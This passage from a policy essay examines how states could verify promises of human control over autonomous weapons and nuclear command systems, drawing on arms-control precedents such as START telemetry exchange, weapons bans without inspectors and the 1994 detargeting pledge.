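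A shared vocabulary for declarations would stop two governments from both promising "human approval" when one means an order for each target and the other means switching the weapon on. Puscas notes a precedent in cyber security, where members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in 2013 to share lists of their national terms. But Prestes and colleagues acknowledge that the standard covers a fairly small set of generic terms and that military use needs further work. Much of the disagreement in Geneva is also about policy. Delegations may understand each other's terms and still disagree about whether a person must choose the moment of attack.

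### When rivals exchanged missile data

For years, the United States and Russia gave each other recorded data from their most important weapons. During a test flight, a missile radios telemetry (measurements of its performance, such as acceleration and stage separation) to engineers on the ground. The other side could read these measurements too, unless the missile's owner encrypted the signal.

The START treaty, signed in 1991, required each side to broadcast all of this telemetry during every test flight of a long-range ballistic missile. With narrow exceptions, it prohibited encryption, jamming and other ways of hiding the data. After the flight, the side that ran the test had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them. The data helped each side check that the other was complying with the treaty's limits, including those on how heavy a load missiles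 could carry.

New START, which took effect in 2011, did not limit that load, so telemetry was less necessary. The two sides exchanged recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five each per year, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. Neither treaty required them to hand over a missile's guidance software.

The exchange ended while New START was still in force. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and in June the United States responded by announcing that it would stop providing telemetry. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

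Rivals exchanged a record of what a weapon did while keeping its code secret, which is the most encouraging part of this history for human control. Küsters and Conradie warn that nuclear methods transfer poorly to AI, because two systems with the same chips and code can behave differently depending on their training. A record of behaviour avoids some of that difficulty.

Missile telemetry was good evidence because the recipient often had its own recording of the same flight, and a false tape might not have matched it. A rival has no such recording of a drone operator's console. New START's method of selection would also be unsuitable, because it let each party choose which of its flights to share data from, and a government could use that choice to leave out attacks that no human approved.

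Test flights were also few, and they took place in peacetime. The closest equivalent for drones would be firings at a test range. Each side could send observers to the console and the range for five firings a year, then receive the sealed engagement record and compare it with what they had seen. This would show that the recording equipment works and what a genuine record looks like, but not how crews behave in a war. The genuine records could help investigators recognize forged ones later.

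### Do the rules need verification?

Some of the oldest limits on weapons have no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments that X-rays can't detect and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. The ICRC (2026) cites the laser ban as proof that a rule can work before a weapon spreads, and wants the same for autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth agree that the laser ban has worked remarkably well so far.

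Civil society can do some of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by non-governmental organizations, as the respected "de facto" verification mechanism for those weapons. They want a similar body for autonomous weapons.

These precedents offer less support than they seem to, because violations of the older rules leave distinctive evidence. Doctors can recognize wounds from expanding bullets, laser attacks leave soldiers blinded, and landmines stay in the ground until someone finds them or steps on them. This evidence allows informal verification, which Scharre and Lamberth think can be enough. But an attack without human approval usually causes the same damage as an attack with it, so civil-society investigators would have little physical evidence that approval was missing.

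The banned weapons were also fairly easy to give up. According to Scharre and Lamberth, most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, and armies hold back in the heat of war because they fear reprisal. That fear depends on the victim noticing the violation. A victim that can't tell whether a violation occurred may fail to respond to a real one or retaliate for an imagined one.

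A hidden autonomous mode could decide a battle in which attacking first matters. Suppose a fleet has 300 targets and 30 operators, each of whom needs 20 seconds per target. The operators would need more than three minutes to approve every attack, whereas a secret autonomous mode could start all 300 at once. CNAS observes that in naval missile warfare, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win. Gubrud and Altmann see a significant risk that states would secretly prepare such modes for weapons officially under human control, above all for swarms meant to destroy major weapons. Altmann adds that fear of this could lead even honest states to keep a hidden option of their own.

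Küsters and Conradie argue that a commitment rivals can't verify has drawbacks but no strategic or humanitarian benefit for the system as a whole. That seems too strong. An army that makes its operators examine each target may avoid killing civilians or shooting down its own aircraft, whatever its enemies do. A state can have good reasons to keep such a rule even if no other state does, although it may abandon the rule if it thinks the rule is making it lose battles.

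Rules without any oversight are common. In Wan, Tefera and colleagues' *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, researchers sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, into four levels:

- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports.
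- Consultation: states can raise concerns, but there is no binding mechanism.
- No oversight.

The last group was the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent of the total. The article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is best read as a quick survey. One of its headings applies the percentage to "all regulated weapons", but the researchers counted agreements, giving a minor regional accord the same weight as a global treaty. The percentage also does not measure how often states obeyed the rules.

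Wan and colleagues consider agreements without oversight fragile, but the history they describe shows that agreements with inspections can also fail. The INF Treaty, which had some of the most intrusive inspections of its time, collapsed in 2019. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The military stakes are a good guide to how much verification a rule needs. Gubrud and Altmann think that declarations, inspections, technical safeguards and investigations of suspicious incidents would be enough for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and targets of no strategic importance. For weapons that could threaten strategic forces, they expect states to need stronger measures. They would first have states declare that they will not develop, test, produce or use fully autonomous weapons, then add detailed limits as people understand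 the technology better.

Governments disagree about whether declarations should lead to anything more. Puscas finds that some states insist confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others treat them as an end in themselves. The United Kingdom argued in 2023 that such measures would not rule out a later treaty, and that any treaty could not work without them. This argument is reasonable if the declarations contain something others can test, because a general promise of human control would give treaty negotiators almost nothing to build on.

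## Nuclear command systems

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. Nobody outside those governments can test the declarations, and methods that rely on records of past attacks can't help. The declarations also differ a good deal in what they promise.

### What the seven governments have promised

Before a nuclear missile leaves its silo, sensors and analysts inform a leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out the order. A state could automate the first or last step and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to launch.

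The table compares wording collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. The three columns on the right contain interpretations of that wording, and some of the governments might read it differently.

| State | Main wording | Launch decision | What informs it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
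| United States (2026) | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France (2022, in a joint paper with the United States) | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes | Critical actions | Critical actions |
| China (2024, with the United States) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | Not stated |
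| Russia (2026, machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| India (2026) | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes, as a principle | Only through a 2024 summit document | Only through the same document |

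The summit document, from a meeting in South Korea on military AI, repeats the 2022 phrase about informing and executing. Britain, France and the United States endorsed it too. Pakistan's own statement supports a principle that other states have adopted, but doesn't describe how Pakistan's forces work. The fact sheet lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

The American wording has changed slightly. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The 2026 version drops those words and adds "in all cases". Read strictly, this extends the commitment beyond critical actions, but also makes it vaguer, because it no longer refers to particular actions that somebody could list.

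It isn't clear what a human "in the loop" means for systems that supply information, such as radar. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets, and a radar has no target to authorize. The phrase might mean that an officer must examine the sensor data before an alert reaches the President, or only that an officer is on duty when it does. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

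Britain separately promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which still allows a good deal of AI in them. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but that sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons or specify which systems are relevant.

Russia's pledge is the hardest to test. A "decisive role" for human judgment could mean that the president decides on every launch, or only that people designed the system and switched it on. Russia also opposes putting "meaningful human control" and "traceability" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them clearly.

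In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that carrying out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", and that AI "should not compromise" this principle, which is weaker wording than "may not". The policy is in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. A positive action is something a person has to do, so the phrase is closer to a human decision point than "control" or "involvement" is. If the crew does nothing, the missile should not launch. But the principle applies after the President has decided, and doesn't cover the warning that led to the decision.

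The newest promise is the least precise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, 2026). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but a human could be involved in an operation without having to approve it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also issued a written declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, which promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI (*China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, Xinhua, 2026).

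### No attacks to sample

A treaty body would have no records of nuclear attacks since 1945 to sample, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. For conventional weapons, it could learn a lot from a few hundred records, since an army fighting a large war may make thousands of attacks a week.

Evidence of human control over nuclear weapons has to exist before a launch, and has to show what the system is able to do. A sealed log of a launch might survive and prove that a machine had fired without approval, but investigators would read it after the missiles had landed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so no check made after a launch can meet Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

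Warning systems produce false alarms in peacetime, and officers have to deal with each one. In 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that American officers had evaluated about 150 false alarms as possible attacks over 18 months. An auditor could sample such alarms to find out who questioned them, what evidence they had and how long they took. This would test the human part of the warning system fairly well, but not the launch procedure, because none of the alarms led to a launch.

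A rival is unlikely to see those records. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, examines the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It reports that French law allows documents on nuclear weapons to stay classified indefinitely, so outsiders can't establish how the French system works. The details of Britain's communications with its submarines are also highly classified. Little is publicly known about how much AI either system contains, although France and Britain are two of the more open nuclear-armed states.

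Some of this secrecy protects safeguards as well as weapons. A nuclear force has to launch when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. A human decision point helps prevent accidental and unauthorized launches, but describing it may help an enemy block authorized ones. A rival that learned which two officers must approve every launch, or which link carries their approval, could try to prevent retaliation by killing the officers or jamming the link.

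Britain discloses that each of its Trident submarines carries a letter from the Prime Minister telling the commander what to do if an attack destroys the government, but it keeps the letters' contents secret. The disclosure helps to deter an attack, and the secrecy prevents an enemy from planning around the instructions. Outsiders can infer that a commander will read the letter, but they can't tell whether it orders retaliation or leaves the choice to the commander.

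The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. If those officers can refuse, a launch still depends on a human decision. Outsiders can't tell whether Russia has kept the officers in the system, and Russia could remove them and still keep its pledge of a "decisive role" for human judgment, as long as the president had switched the system on.

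### The promise to stop aiming missiles

In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that they would "detarget" their strategic missiles by 30 May. This is the closest precedent for a nuclear commitment carried out in software. It changed only the target data in the missiles' computers, while the missiles stayed in their silos and submarines with their warheads attached. The American Minuteman III needed some target in its memory, so the Air Force set it to hit the open ocean.

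Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that commanders could reverse detargeting within seconds by reloading the target coordinates. A Russian missile launched by accident with no target programmed, they wrote, would automatically switch back to its wartime target. By their account, the detargeting pledge gave Americans little protection even against an accidental launch.

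Neither side could check the other's compliance. The 1994 declaration didn't provide for inspections, and the inspectors who counted warheads under the START treaty had no right to read a missile's guidance computer. Access would have achieved little anyway, because an inspector who had found the ocean coordinates in a missile, or recorded a hash of its memory, would not have known where it was aimed a minute later.

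Detargeting still made an accidental launch less dangerous, because an American missile launched by mistake would have fallen into the sea, whether or not Russia could confirm this. But it did nothing to restrain a deliberate attack, since a government that had decided to attack would have restored the targets.

Removing people from a launch procedure could take much longer than changing a target if the procedure depends on hardware and many trained crews, as coded locks and the two-person rule do. Engineers might have to rewire launch centres, test a new automatic route and retrain the people who maintain it, and each step creates a chance of discovery. A promise of human control is therefore more credible when it concerns parts that are slow to change than when it concerns software that interprets radar signals, which an update could change overnight.

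### What a state could show in advance

A state could begin by publishing design principles. The United States, for example, has long had a public standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. The standard reveals what engineers must achieve without revealing the design. A state could publish similar principles for human control, such as that no software can generate the codes that authenticate a launch order, or that an officer must examine sensor data before an alert reaches the leader.

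A rival couldn't confirm that either principle was being followed. Legislators would benefit more, because they could ask for test results showing whether the armed forces meet the standard. An engineer ordered to break the standard would also know that something was wrong.

Experts from rival states could also explain their safeguards to one another. The United States and Russia cooperated in a more practical way at the end of 1999, when Russian officers spent about three weeks in Colorado watching missile-warning data alongside American officers, in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. The two governments agreed in 2000 to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. It would have let each side ask about a puzzling alert before acting on it, but it wouldn't have shown who could authorize a launch.

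Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's study debated the risk of sharing test methods. Better testing may make a rival's warning system more reliable, which makes an accidental war less likely. But it may also help the rival build a better nuclear force, and the rival may learn something about the other side's systems. The safest methods to share are probably general ones, such as how to detect corrupted training data. The United States and China have created a possible forum for this, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

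In an exercise at a training site, outside observers might watch a crew receive ten launch orders, three of them defective, and check that the crew rejected those three and that nobody could complete a launch alone. But the host would choose the crew and the site, and could have a second launch route that it didn't demonstrate. Exercises also give a system's owner only limited evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article by the retired American general Jack Shanahan, calls them "crucial, yet insufficient" because no current simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis.

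In a national fail-safe review, a government asks an independent panel with full access to look for ways its weapons could be launched by mistake or without authority. The Pentagon commissioned one in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress required another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Such a panel can examine the code, question the officers and study past false alarms without revealing anything to other countries. A rival would see only a summary, and would have to judge whether the panel was free to criticize. As with reviews of attacks, a summary that reported faults would be more persuasive than one that reported none.

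The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a more regular version, in which military officials report on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and independent auditors check that they follow best practice. If all the nuclear-armed states answered the same questions every year, outsiders could at least notice when an answer changed or disappeared. A sealed list of AI components, disclosed one entry at a time like the escrow designed for North Korea's nuclear sites, could stop a state from rewriting its earlier answers, but it couldn't show that the first list was complete.

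None of this works well until governments agree on what they are reporting. Su and colleagues observe that one state may equate human control with a person in the loop and another with a person on the loop. The meaning of "NC3" also varies. In China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while in the United States it includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. If both governments declared that their NC3 contained no AI, their declarations would cover different systems.

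Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing, and clarify what human oversight requires for each nuclear function. Technical standards and oversight would then need to support principles of accountability and of safety and reliability testing. For the near term, the SIPRI report favours concrete, easily achieved goals. It suggests using existing forums, such as the summits on responsible military AI, which also include states without nuclear weapons.

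These are mostly preparations for verification, but starting with functions is sensible. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether "an officer can see the original radar data behind every alert", while "a human controls our nuclear weapons" is too broad to test. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear or AI matters. The existing pledges' overlap on the launch decision supports this, though governments may find agreement easy there partly because nobody can check it.

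### An exercise with four fictional countries

Wehsener and colleagues also tested how people might use AI in a nuclear crisis. The US State Department sponsored the study, whose participants included policymakers, nuclear specialists and AI researchers. In a tabletop exercise, players acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role grew over the rounds. It first entered the command system, then combined several streams of data, then advised on decisions, and finally helped to choose targets. Between these steps, players had to respond to a rival that matched their systems and to attacks on the AI that advised them.

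Players trusted human advice more than advice from machines. They worried that an enemy had corrupted the data, and asked for accuracy figures that the scenario didn't supply. They mostly accepted a program for reducing casualties but were much warier of one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some weren't comfortable using the AI but wanted to leave it running during the crisis so that they could test it.

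This distrust seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias, in which people followed bad advice from machines. Part of the difference may be that AI researchers were in the room asking hard questions. Wehsener and colleagues say the results would probably have been very different if the only participants had been decision makers with limited technical backgrounds. The exercise didn't measure the size of the gap in trust, and participants didn't face a real ten-minute deadline for deciding whether to retaliate.

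Some players proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development. The adversary would have had no way to verify this claim.

The study sorts its proposed confidence-building measures into four groups:

- Limits on AI in certain weapons and military systems, including nuclear command.
- Shared standards for safety, testing and responsible use.
- Better communication in a crisis, for example through hotlines and joint data centres.
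- Education, and exchanges of knowledge between governments and with industry.

Each measure can take forms that require different amounts of effort and cooperation. For human control, the least demanding form is an official's statement that every AI system related to launch will have a human in the loop, and the most demanding is a multilateral agreement that requires one in certain systems. For testing, the most demanding example is a multilateral agreement on standards, with inspections to verify compliance. Participants also suggested zero-knowledge reviews of algorithms. Today's nuclear pledges are near the least demanding form of human control, and no nuclear-armed state has accepted inspections of its command software.

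### When AI shapes the warning

Even perfect evidence that a leader must approve every launch would not address a large part of the danger. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, a speech in Washington, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and influences what commanders believe. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, included AI in systems outside the nuclear force, such as the intelligence tools used to inform the same leaders about a conventional war.

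AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government will delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, but argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation. If that is right, the pledges that cover only the launch decision forbid something governments had little wish to do.

In 1983, a partly automated Soviet satellite system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the report was false, partly because it showed only five missiles and a real attack would have involved many more. Petrov had no authority to launch, so a state could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep a promise that its leader alone decides on nuclear use.

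AI can also weaken a safeguard that appears unchanged. Warning centres compare independent sensors, such as satellites and ground radars, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack in some unusual situation. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do is one in a million. But if one AI program interprets the data from both and has a one in 1,000 chance of misreading the situation, the leader may see two confirmations that come from the same error. The risk of two false confirmations is then a thousand times higher, even though the number of sensors hasn't changed and the leader still has to approve the launch.

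This suggests that promising that a leader will receive at least two warnings, based on data that have not passed through the same software, would be better than promising that "a human decides." A national panel could check that the promise was kept by examining wiring diagrams and code. A rival state probably couldn't, because giving it the diagrams would also show it where to attack.

Human approval is still useful despite this objection. A software fault can't directly cause a launch that requires a person to act, and the person may know something the machine doesn't, as Petrov did. AI might even improve the decision. Su and colleagues note that it could give leaders more time to respond by processing sensor data faster, and participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise thought it essential that any AI in nuclear command do this. A government could help outsiders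 judge its pledge by stating the minimum time its leader would have to consider the evidence, although many governments would be reluctant to tell an enemy how slowly they might react.

Some leaders may have almost no time to assess an attack. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI in its response. It could do so and still support human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, even if the person deciding had time only to read the AI's output.
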